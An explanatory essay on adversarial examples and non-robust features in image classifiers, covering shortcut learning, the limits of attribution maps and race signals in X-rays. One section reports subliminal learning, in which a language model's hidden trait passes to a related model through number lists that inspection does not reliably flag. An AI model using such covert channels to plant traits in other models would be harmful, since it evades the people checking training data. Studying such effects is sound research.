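Researchers can extract patterns from a trained network that nobody would have thought to plant there. The changes that produce adversarial examples usually look like faint static, if people can see them at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these changes consist of non-robust features, which are fragile patterns that do predict the right label on ordinary photographs. Many researchers had previously treated the changes as a flaw in the network, perhaps caused by quirks of its training data. If the paper is right, some explanations that look like noise may be accurate.

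### Useful features and robust features

Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some positive number ρ, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images and their labels. It is *γ-robustly useful* if it still predicts the label after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

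E[inf<sub>δ∈Δ(x)</sub> y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes, usually those too small to notice, and inf is the lowest value the adversary can reach with them. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

Suppose an image consists of 100 independent measurements, each normally distributed with mean 0.3y and variance 1, where y is the label, +1 or −1. The sign of one measurement gives the right label 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If an adversary shifts every measurement by 0.6 against the label, each shift is smaller than the measurement's standard deviation, so no single measurement looks odd. But the mean of the average is now −0.3y, so its sign is right only 0.1% of the time.

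After scaling, the average has a usefulness of 0.95, which the attack changes to −0.95. A single measurement with mean 3y and variance 1 would have the same usefulness and accuracy, but shifting it by 0.6 would lower its accuracy only to 99.2%. The average is fragile because each of its many measurements carries only a little evidence about the label. Ordinary training rewards a network for predicting labels, so it doesn't favor the more robust feature.

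An accurate attribution map for a network that used the average would show 100 equally faint dots. A person who checked the measurements one at a time would find each nearly useless and might well dismiss the map as noise.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a new class and changed the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class. They limited the change to a Euclidean length of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size shifts each number by about two steps on the usual 256-level scale.

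They labelled each altered image with its new class and trained a fresh network on these images, which look mislabelled to a person. They then tested the network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version of the experiment, they chose the new classes at random. In the other, they used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every bird "cat". They repeated both versions on photographs of nine broad groups of animals from ImageNet, a larger collection.

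| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next label in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the altered images must have taught the network something that also holds for ordinary photographs.

The next-label version is more convincing because a network could have fitted the training set by learning that cat shapes mean "deer", and it would then have been wrong about almost every test photograph. Instead, the network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the next label for only 16.2%. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with changes calculated from a network trained to resist adversarial examples. This time, the fresh network gave the correct label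 5.8% of the time and the next label 65.5% of the time, so it had learned the visible shapes. The useful patterns in the main experiment must therefore have come from the changes that fooled the ordinary network.

### Taking the patterns out of the data

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from a training set. They began with *adversarial training*, in which a program keeps altering the training images to fool the network while the network learns to classify them correctly anyway. This produced a robust network. For each training image x, they then took an unrelated training image and adjusted it to minimise

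‖g(x<sub>r</sub>) − g(x)‖,

where g gives the activations of the robust network's last hidden layer and x<sub>r</sub> is the adjusted image. The result produces almost the same activations as x, and they gave it x's label. Anything the robust network ignores should come mostly from the unrelated starting image and therefore have no connection with the label. Finally, they trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way. For comparison, they built another dataset by the same method from an ordinary network.

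| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary test images | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images built from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the vulnerability depends partly on the photographs, not just on the network or its training method. The images built from an ordinary network mostly resembled the unrelated starting images, yet a new network trained on them classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

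The removal was far from complete. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an attack that could change every pixel by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale. Adversarial training gave 61.6% accuracy under this attack, while ordinary training on robustified images gave 2.0%. They found that the robustified images still contained non-robust features, which would account for much of the gap.

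Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their experiments that interpretability methods with built-in priors about explanations, such as SmoothGrad's smoothing of gradients, hide features that the network uses. They argued that we should not expect explanations to be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on non-robust features. They proposed building human preferences into training rather than into the explanation.

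How serious this is depends on how heavily ordinary networks rely on such features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) interprets the experiments as showing that non-robust features can account for "much if not all" of the networks' high accuracy. The 87.7% figure shows that these features alone can support high accuracy, but a network may rely on them much less when it can also use visible shapes.

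### Whether the first network leaked its knowledge

The wrong-looking labels all came from a network trained on correct ones. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suspected that this alone could explain the result. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, had it label the training images, and kept just the 18,768 it got wrong, without altering them. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

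Wallace used a network trained to recognise handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". He then trained a new network on those pictures and labels. It recognised 91.0% of handwritten digits, although there were none in its training data. He concluded that a trained network's mistakes carry information about what it has learned, and that the experiment with adversarial images is a special case of this.

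Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the description but rejected the objection. Their experiments also work when the new network has a different architecture, so the new network cannot be copying the old one's weights. It can only learn features, and a feature that was useless for photographs would not help it classify them. They suggest that Wallace's half-trained network may have associated green backgrounds with frogs. A new network trained on its errors would then learn the same association, which is often correct.

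This reply is good because the first network was not used to alter the test photographs, so whatever the new network uses to classify them must be in those photographs and correlate with the correct class. Wallace's results still show that learning from wrong labels does not by itself mean the pattern is invisible to people, since his networks may have learned from visible colours and backgrounds.

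Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much visible features could have contributed to the original experiment's results. He trained a simple classifier, limited to ten provably robust features, on the altered images. With random new labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, well above the 10% expected from guessing. This can happen because an attack aimed at "frog" also makes an image slightly more frog-like in visible ways, and a classifier can learn from these slight changes over thousands of images. With the next-label version, his classifier scored only 6.8%, below chance. Some of the 63.3% accuracy in the random-label experiment therefore probably came from robust features, while the 43.7% in the next-label version is better evidence for non-robust ones.

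### Two ways to make a non-robust feature

Some features that meet the definition of a useful, non-robust feature may not deserve the name. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructed two types from the pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. An *ensemble* combines many weak, non-robust features into a strong one, much as averaging 100 measurements gives a more reliable estimate than a single measurement. A *containment* mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, non-robust one.

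For example, let r be a robust feature that always equals the label, and let n be pure noise that a tiny change to the image can shift by 3. The scaled mixture (r + n)/√2 has a usefulness of 1/√2, or 0.71, but an adversary who shifts n can push this down to (1 − 3)/√2, or −1.41. The mixture is therefore a useful, non-robust feature by the definition, even though everything useful about it comes from r, which people may be able to see.

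Adversarial examples would be much less interesting if the networks had relied on containments, because the invisible part, n, would be useless for prediction. The next-label experiment makes that reliance unlikely. An attack on a containment would change only n, so r would still indicate the original class. As Engstrom and colleagues point out, a new network trained on the altered images would then learn to connect r with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs. The networks in the experiment did not fail, so the altered images must have contained something more like an ensemble. The experiments therefore distinguish the two types better than the definition does, and Goh describes finding a definition that separates them as an open problem.

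### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Even if some adversarial changes contain useful patterns, others may be plain errors. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to make the second kind on purpose. His program looks for a change that fools one network, f, while ten other networks f<sub>i</sub> with the same architecture continue to give the right answer. It does so by minimising

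L(f, x, t) + E<sub>i</sub>[L(f<sub>i</sub>, x, y)],

where L is the network's error for a given label, t is the wrong class the attacker wants, y is the correct class, and E<sub>i</sub> averages over the ten networks. A pattern that really indicated class t would probably sway the other networks too, so the search avoids it.

The method worked almost every time against the chosen network. When Nakkiran limited the total length of the change, ordinary attacks also fooled a newly trained network in 82.5% of cases, but his attacks fooled it in only 1.7%. He then repeated the next-label experiment with his own examples. The new network gave the correct label for just 2.8% of ordinary test images and the next label for 70.8%. It had learned to match the visible shapes to the next label, because the changes contained no useful pattern to learn.

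His comparison runs with ordinary attacks also show how much the original result depends on the set-up. With a limit of 2.5 on the length of the change, five times the original limit, the new network gave the correct label 33.2% of the time and the next label 27.3% of the time. When he instead limited how much each pixel could change, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the network relied more on the visible shapes. Networks can learn the invisible patterns, but they do not always rely on them more than on visible ones.

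Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data don't require it to be. He made all-black and all-white pictures, added a little random noise to the pixels, and mislabelled a tenth of the pictures. With pixel values between roughly −1 and 1, a simple rule based on overall brightness would resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a network had learned the training labels almost perfectly, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to flip its answer on nearly every test picture. To fit the mislabelled examples, the network had to change its score sharply between similar pictures. When Nakkiran stopped the training early, the network was robust.

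Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never meant to rule out such bugs. They claimed only that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing the bugs will not get rid of adversarial examples. Both sides therefore agree that an invisible change can be a predictive pattern or a quirk of one network, and a person looking at the pixels cannot tell which.

### Sorting features from bugs

Crawford and colleagues have proposed a way to tell whether an altered image fools a network through predictive patterns or through a bug in that network. They train four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random start, and measure the difference between the copies' average output for the original image and for the altered one. They divide this by the typical difference between an ordinary image of one class and an ordinary image of the other. A score near 1 means the copies respond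 as they would to a real change of class, while a score near 0 means they hardly respond, which suggests a bug in the attacked network.

When the attacker could make only very small changes, many of the successful examples were bugs. Once the allowed changes passed a certain size, most of them used non-robust features. This fits the idea that altering a pattern many networks share takes a larger change to the image than exploiting a kink in one network's score.

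The researchers also tested both kinds under the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while those made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time. This makes sense if training teaches a network to respond to patterns that survive such changes, whereas a bug depends on the exact position of each pixel.

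Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum. They also warn that the score may be unreliable for tasks on which repeated training runs give very different networks. Researchers could similarly test a map or a latent that nobody can interpret by checking whether the same pattern reappears in other copies of the network, but success would show only that the pattern isn't peculiar to one copy.

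### Patterns that other learning methods do not pick up

All of these networks learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels. They tried three methods: *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to recognise that two altered versions of a picture belong together; *masked image modelling*, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise from a picture.

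Following Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, the researchers used networks trained with labels to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10. They trained a network on each version with each method, then tested how accurately a simple classifier could identify the classes from the network's activations. To make the methods comparable, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with normal photographs. The lowest ratio among the methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features. Contrastive learning reached 0.43 on non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the ratios for non-robust features were 0.65 with labels, 0.14 with a diffusion model and 0.07 with contrastive learning.

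The failure also occurred in the other direction. Li and colleagues started from random noise and used a contrastive network to build a non-robust dataset. Accuracy was 60.0% when a new network learned from this dataset contrastively, but only 18.7% when a network learned from labels and 13.7% with a diffusion model. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning, and are "not real features".

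The results show that these patterns depend heavily on the learning method, but they don't establish whether the patterns are real. A method that never sees labels may ignore a real pattern because its task doesn't require it. In the example with 100 measurements, each measurement has a total variance of 1.09, of which the label accounts for only 0.09. Knowing the label would reduce the squared error of a method that tries to reconstruct the measurements by just 8%, so the method could do quite well without finding the class. Yet the label can be recovered with 99.9% accuracy from all the measurements together.

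Whether a non-robust feature counts as real depends on what a researcher wants to learn. To explain how a particular classifier works, the researcher should count the feature as real if the classifier responds to it on ordinary photographs. A researcher who hopes to learn about frogs from the classifier needs to know whether the pattern is a property of frogs or only appears when this kind of network processes pictures of them.

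### Buckner's third possibility

The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, thinks the dispute has relied on too simple a choice between signal and noise. A non-robust feature could also be an artifact of how the network processes photographs. Such an artifact would predict the label, as a signal does, without being a property of the objects photographed.

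A lens flare, for example, provides good information about the light's direction and strength, but its shape depends on the lens as much as on the light. Buckner gives a more personal example from a forest in Germany where he used to cycle. Sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shimmer in his vision. He had such auras nowhere else in the country, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, even though it was not part of the forest.

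The *Gibbs phenomenon* is a mathematical case that is closer to what a network does. Suppose we try to build a square wave, which jumps between −1 and 1, out of smooth waves:

(4/π)(sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …).

With five terms, the sum overshoots the top of the square wave just after each jump and peaks at about 1.18 instead of 1. With 125 terms, the peak is still about 1.18, but it lies 25 times closer to the jump. No finite number of terms removes the overshoot, which is very useful for locating the jump but misleading about the signal's height. In Buckner's medical example, it could help someone time a heartbeat from an electrocardiogram, but using the same curve to set a pacemaker's voltage could lead to a serious mistake.

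The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues refute the idea that all adversarial changes are noise, but an artifact of this sort would produce the same results. If every network of a certain kind produced the equivalent of an overshoot at the edges of a frog, the overshoot would predict "frog" on new photographs, new networks could learn from it, and adversarial examples made for one network would fool others.

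### Emeralds that are grue

Buckner compares the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. The mention of a time in its definition doesn't show that "grue" is the artificial term, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" could define green as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is well established in our practices.

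A version of this puzzle arises for networks. Nakkiran notes that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural data. For example, given a feature that detects frogs, we can define another that gives the same answer on ordinary photographs and the opposite answer on slightly altered ones. No test on ordinary photographs can distinguish the two. Nakkiran argues that this makes the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues empty, because every dataset contains non-robust features under it.

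The philosopher W. V. Quine partly answered Goodman by arguing that evolution has shaped our sense of which things are alike, so features that seem natural to us have probably been worth tracking. Non-robust features are unnatural in this sense, but Buckner doesn't take that as a reason to reject them. Quine expected mature sciences to outgrow our inborn sense of similarity and keep whichever features predict best. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us. Those contrasts may be essential for explaining which mates the birds choose, so a pattern is not an artifact just because people cannot see it.

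Buckner wants researchers to classify non-robust features and find out which architectures and settings produce each type. He suggests that scientists might keep Goh's ensembles but replace containments, which he likens to "grue", with a better feature. He describes ensembles as robust, but Goh constructed them as examples of fragile features. An ensemble may be worth keeping for its predictions, but an adversary could still exploit it.

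### When agreement between networks is independent

To decide whether a pattern is an artifact, Buckner recommends *triangulation*, a standard practice in sociology. No single survey method is fully trustworthy, so sociologists ask the same question by several methods and trust an answer more when those methods agree on it. Similarly, a pattern that many learning methods find in the same data is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them. Buckner admits that we don't know which differences between methods matter, so we may vary the wrong ones.

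Suppose a pattern that belongs to the data would appear in 90% of networks of any design, while an artifact of one design would appear in 90% of networks with that design and 10% of others. Finding the pattern in ten networks with that design doesn't help us tell which explanation is right, because the result is equally likely under both. Finding it in one network with a truly different design raises the odds that it belongs to the data ninefold.

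The 30 copies that Woerl and colleagues trained had very different gradient maps, so a pattern that all copies share is unlikely to be an accident of one random start. The score of Crawford and colleagues uses four extra networks with the same architecture, training data and training procedure as the attacked one. A high score therefore rules out a quirk of one set of weights, but not an artifact of the design they share. Crawford and colleagues nevertheless interpret a high score as a sign that the pattern belongs to the data.

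Changing the architecture helps less than changing the learning method. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-label images made with one network. The architectures that learned most from the images were also the ones most easily fooled by that network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if they had picked up the same patterns. But all five learned from the same labels. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples worked well across three architectures that had learned from labels, but badly between two networks with the same architecture when one had learned contrastively.

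A failure to transfer is harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues made adversarial examples with the standard contrastive objective, a classifier's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When they simplified the objective so that it pushed the altered image's activations away from the original's, accuracy fell to 33.2%. An attack aimed directly at the labels reduced it to 0.8%. Part of the failure to transfer therefore came from how they made the examples, not from a lack of shared patterns.

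Networks can also agree because they were trained on the same photographs, including any quirk in how people collected them. Ilyas and colleagues partly checked for this with CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers assembled later. Their networks trained on altered images with random labels scored 55% on it, and those trained with next labels scored 44%, so most of what the networks learned was not specific to the original test images.

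People are perhaps the most independent comparison available, since they differ from these networks in design and training. Buckner cites a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed, much better than chance, which label a computer would give them. This suggests that some of the patterns are not entirely alien to people, though picking the right label from a list is much easier than seeing the pattern without help.

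### A hidden signal between related language models

Some patterns have a strong effect on one family of models and almost none on others. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed the language model GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.

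The lists have no recognisable connection with owls, and language models that the researchers used to inspect such data did not reliably detect the hidden trait. Lists from one model also generally failed to influence a model with a different *base*, the trained network that a teacher or student starts from. One exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models that reportedly began from the same weights.

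A short calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Let θ be the shared starting weights, and let the teacher's weights be θ + d, where d is a small change that includes the love of owls. For an input z, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J(z)d, where J(z) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One small training step towards the teacher's output moves the student's weights by s = αJ(z)<sup>T</sup>J(z)d, where α is the step size. It follows that

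s · d = α‖J(z)d‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A model with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument does not apply to it.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the same effect in a small teacher network trained on handwritten digits. They gave it three extra outputs that played no part in learning the digits. They then trained a student with the same starting weights only to match these extra outputs on pictures of random noise, and it could recognise more than half of the digits. Students with different starting weights did not learn to do this, so the extra outputs were informative only to a student that started with the same weights as the teacher. Wallace's network, by contrast, learned digits from labelled clothing despite starting from fresh random weights, because his labels contained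 information that another network could use.

Triangulation would correctly classify the owl signal as specific to one family of models, since the signal doesn't reflect a general fact about owls or numbers. That is a poor reason to ignore it, because the lists could change the behaviour of any model that shares the teacher's base, even though someone who checked them with an unrelated model would probably find nothing.

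## Shortcuts that come from how the data were collected

A pattern can predict the right label in every test and still depend on how the pictures were collected. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from a different source, where the intended rule would still work.

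In one example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When researchers moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures from the original source could have separated these rules from the intended one, which was to look at the shape.

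A more serious case involved a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays, which did well at several hospitals and surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a similar failure in models for detecting COVID-19. A model's *AUC* is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose 30% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 5% at another, with equal numbers of patients from each. A model that uses only the hospital to predict pneumonia will reach an AUC of 0.72 across both hospitals, but only 0.5 within either one.

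A shortcut can be a robust feature. The metal token is plainly visible, and a tiny adversarial change would not hide it, but it stops being useful when the hospital changes. Conversely, the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found still worked on a newer test set. A feature can also be both non-robust and tied to its data source. Geirhos and colleagues think that shortcut learning explains at least some adversarial examples.

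### The watermark on the horses

A shortcut can be visible, so an attribution map may show it. The best-known example is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats "Clever Hans" behaviour as another name for using a shortcut.

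Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep network with an older type of image classifier, which summarises small local patterns in each part of a picture and then weighs the summaries. Both were trained to recognise objects in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, and they recognised horses about equally well. The researchers made maps with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which divides a class score among the pixels. For one photograph, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner.

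That corner contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the collection. When the researchers edited the tag out, the older classifier no longer labelled the image as a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier labelled it a horse, which confirmed that the odd map had correctly shown the classifier's reliance on the tag.

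The deep network also used a shortcut. It needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. This usually produced a plain blue margin around aeroplanes, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers missed this when they inspected the maps by eye, but found it with a program that grouped similar maps across a whole class. They then confirmed that changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

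### Highlighted without being evidence

The edited pictures matter more to this argument than the map does. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that the horse watermark was also prominent in a map for VGG16, a deep network, and treats this as confirmation that the network relied on it. But in *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found that maps highlight watermarks even for networks trained on images without them.

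Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to the answer. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, there was no watermark. They tested every network on all three versions.

| Watermark in training | AUC, watermark linked to dogs | AUC, watermark on half of each | AUC, no watermark |
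|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network had clearly learned a shortcut, since its AUC fell sharply once the watermark no longer indicated a dog, but the maps hardly reflected this. When a watermark was present, all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever network the researchers explained. The presence of a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a clue or unrelated to the label in training accounted for at most 3%. An edge detector produced similar results.

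Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly show which parts of a picture stand out. They also reversed the brightness scale, so that dark pixels had high values instead of low ones. Two of the methods then gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. The picture looks the same under either scale, so this result is hard to explain if the maps show what the networks had learned about watermarks.

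Some of the highlighting may still be faithful. The network trained without watermarks did slightly worse when they appeared, so they affected its answers. An input can also help a network even if it carries no information about the label by itself. Suppose one pixel is x₁ = s + w, where s indicates a dog and w is the brightness added by the watermark, and another is x₂ = w. The score x₁ − x₂ = s removes the watermark's effect. Its gradient is (1, −1), so a map gives x₂ as much importance as x₁, although x₂ alone is useless for finding dogs. Clark and colleagues call such an input a *suppressor*. Removing the watermark from both pixels leaves this score unchanged, but would change the score of a network that treated the watermark as a sign of a dog.

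Lapuschkin and colleagues made this kind of edit, so their conclusion about the horses holds despite the objection. Their maps of the same photograph also differed between the two classifiers, which suggests that the maps depend on more than the picture, although they used a different version of the attribution method for each classifier. In another of their experiments, the maps for a network playing a pinball video game did not highlight the flippers, which were always on the screen. The network had stopped using them and was scoring by nudging the table. Maps can therefore reflect what a network does, but a bright watermark on a map is only a reason to edit the picture and check whether the network's output changes.

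### Pixels that are enough for an answer

Another approach avoids importance scores and looks for a small part of the picture that is enough to produce the network's answer. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, define a *sufficient input subset* as a minimal set of pixels S for which

f<sub>c</sub>(x<sub>S</sub>) ≥ τ.

Here x<sub>S</sub> is the picture with every pixel outside S replaced by the average colour, f<sub>c</sub> is the network's confidence in class c, and τ is a chosen threshold. At each step, the search removes the pixel whose absence reduces confidence least. It does not favour smooth or connected regions, because the researchers did not want human expectations to shape the result.

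On CIFAR-10, the sets that kept confidence at 99% covered less than 5% of the picture on average, or about 50 pixels. They looked like scattered dots. Four people who tried to classify pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels were right 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. A network might simply be overconfident about strange inputs, so Carter and colleagues trained new networks on nothing but the selected pixels and tested them on test images reduced in the same way. These are the results for one architecture, ResNet18:

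| Training images | Whole test images | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | – | 95.0% | – |
| Random 5% of pixels | – | – | 51.3% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real regularities of the dataset, which a network can use to classify new photographs without anything a person would recognise. The retraining is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the original network also helped to choose the pixels in the test images. Suppose the search tended to keep pixels on the left when that network predicted "cat" and on the right when it predicted "dog". A new network could then learn to infer the prediction from the pixels' positions, even if they were all grey. The researchers selected pixels for the class the network predicted, not the true class. This kept the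 correct labels from leaking into the pictures, but the network's predictions could still leak. The new network's 95.0% accuracy is almost exactly the same as the original network's, which would be expected whether the pixels contained enough evidence to classify the images or their positions revealed the original network's predictions.

Random pixels cannot leak an answer in this way, so the 51.3% is the cleaner result. It shows that about 50 random pixels contain a good deal of information about a photograph, probably through colours such as the blue of the sky. It is unclear how much more information the selected pixels contain. When pictures were reduced to the pixels that one ResNet18 selected, other networks trained on whole images recognised only 26% to 29% of them. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that different networks rely on different patterns.

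A sufficient set is also only one of many possible sufficient sets. On ImageNet, the sets often lay near the edges of the photographs, and for one traffic light the set consisted of pixels in the sky. Carter and colleagues infer that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But they used a faster search for these larger pictures. On CIFAR-10, that search also favoured edges and selected different pixels than the slower search did. Both searches found sufficient sets, so the network can classify images from pixels near the edges, but the preference for edges may come partly from the search. In one CIFAR-10 network, the researchers traced a cluster of pixels along the bottom border to how the slower search broke ties, so that cluster is a tool artifact.

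### Recorded race in X-rays

Medical imaging provides the clearest example of a strong signal that nobody could find. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category and not a biological one. Radiologists widely believe that race is almost impossible to tell from a scan. The networks reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the dataset used for training, and 0.91 to 0.98 on those from other hospitals. They also did well on CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

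The researchers first checked the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses recorded for each patient gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Bone density differs somewhat between groups on average, so they capped the brightness of the X-rays to hide dense bone, but the AUC stayed at about 0.95. For patients with no recorded disease, it was between 0.91 and 0.95. However, the AUC was only 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases. Disease may matter more than the other tests suggest, or the network may have had fewer images to learn from.

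To find where in the picture the signal was, they trained networks on X-rays with either the fine detail or the coarse structure removed. The networks did well without fine detail until the pictures were very blurred, and did well without coarse structure even when the radiologists could not recognise the pictures as X-rays. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives results for X-rays cut into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Using a single square from the top row gave 0.87 or 0.88, though the middle square of the bottom row gave only 0.60. Covering the regions that attribution maps highlighted did not remove the signal either.

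Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate a cue by location, level of detail or any of the patient characteristics they tested. A single setting on the X-ray machine could explain this, as could a subtle anatomical difference spread through the whole body. If a setting multiplies the contrast of an image x by c, it also multiplies every frequency component by c, because the Fourier transform of cx is c times that of x. Coarse structure, fine detail and every patch of the image would then carry a trace of the setting. Software that rescales each image could remove this trace, but other differences in how a machine records and processes an image can also affect the whole image.

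The researchers considered this possibility and found that networks trained on images from one hospital or one type of equipment could still predict race. This is evidence that differences between hospitals or machines are not the whole explanation, but it does not rule out differences in how staff use the same machine for different patients. Race prediction got worse on digitised copies of X-rays, so the signal depends partly on how an image was made.

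Later work has concentrated on this possibility. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the signal might be in the pixels' grey levels rather than the physical structures they show. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the settings used to take an X-ray affect what networks infer about race. Correcting for these settings also reduced underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely declaring a patient healthy, which can leave the patient untreated.

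*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and concludes that race prediction relies largely on confounders unrelated to biology, meaning factors that vary with race and affect the image. The paper uses a tool that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, and applies it to images of White and Asian patients. These descriptions can suggest cues, but they do not measure how much a network's accuracy depends on those cues, and they miss differences that are hard to put into words. A study of heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, also attributes race prediction to confounders. But its networks predicted race less accurately than the X-ray networks and did not transfer well to another institution, so they may not have used the same signal.

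These findings suggest that image acquisition explains part of the effect, possibly a large part, but they do not establish how much. They show that a setting influences predictions, but not that the AUC would fall from 0.98 to near 0.5 if every patient had the same settings. There may not even be a single correct figure. If anatomy and machine settings each allowed an AUC of 0.98 on their own, removing either would leave the AUC unchanged, and each would seem to explain nothing. The same problem affects the tests in which Gichoya and colleagues removed one possible cue at a time and trained a new network, because that network could still use the remaining cues.

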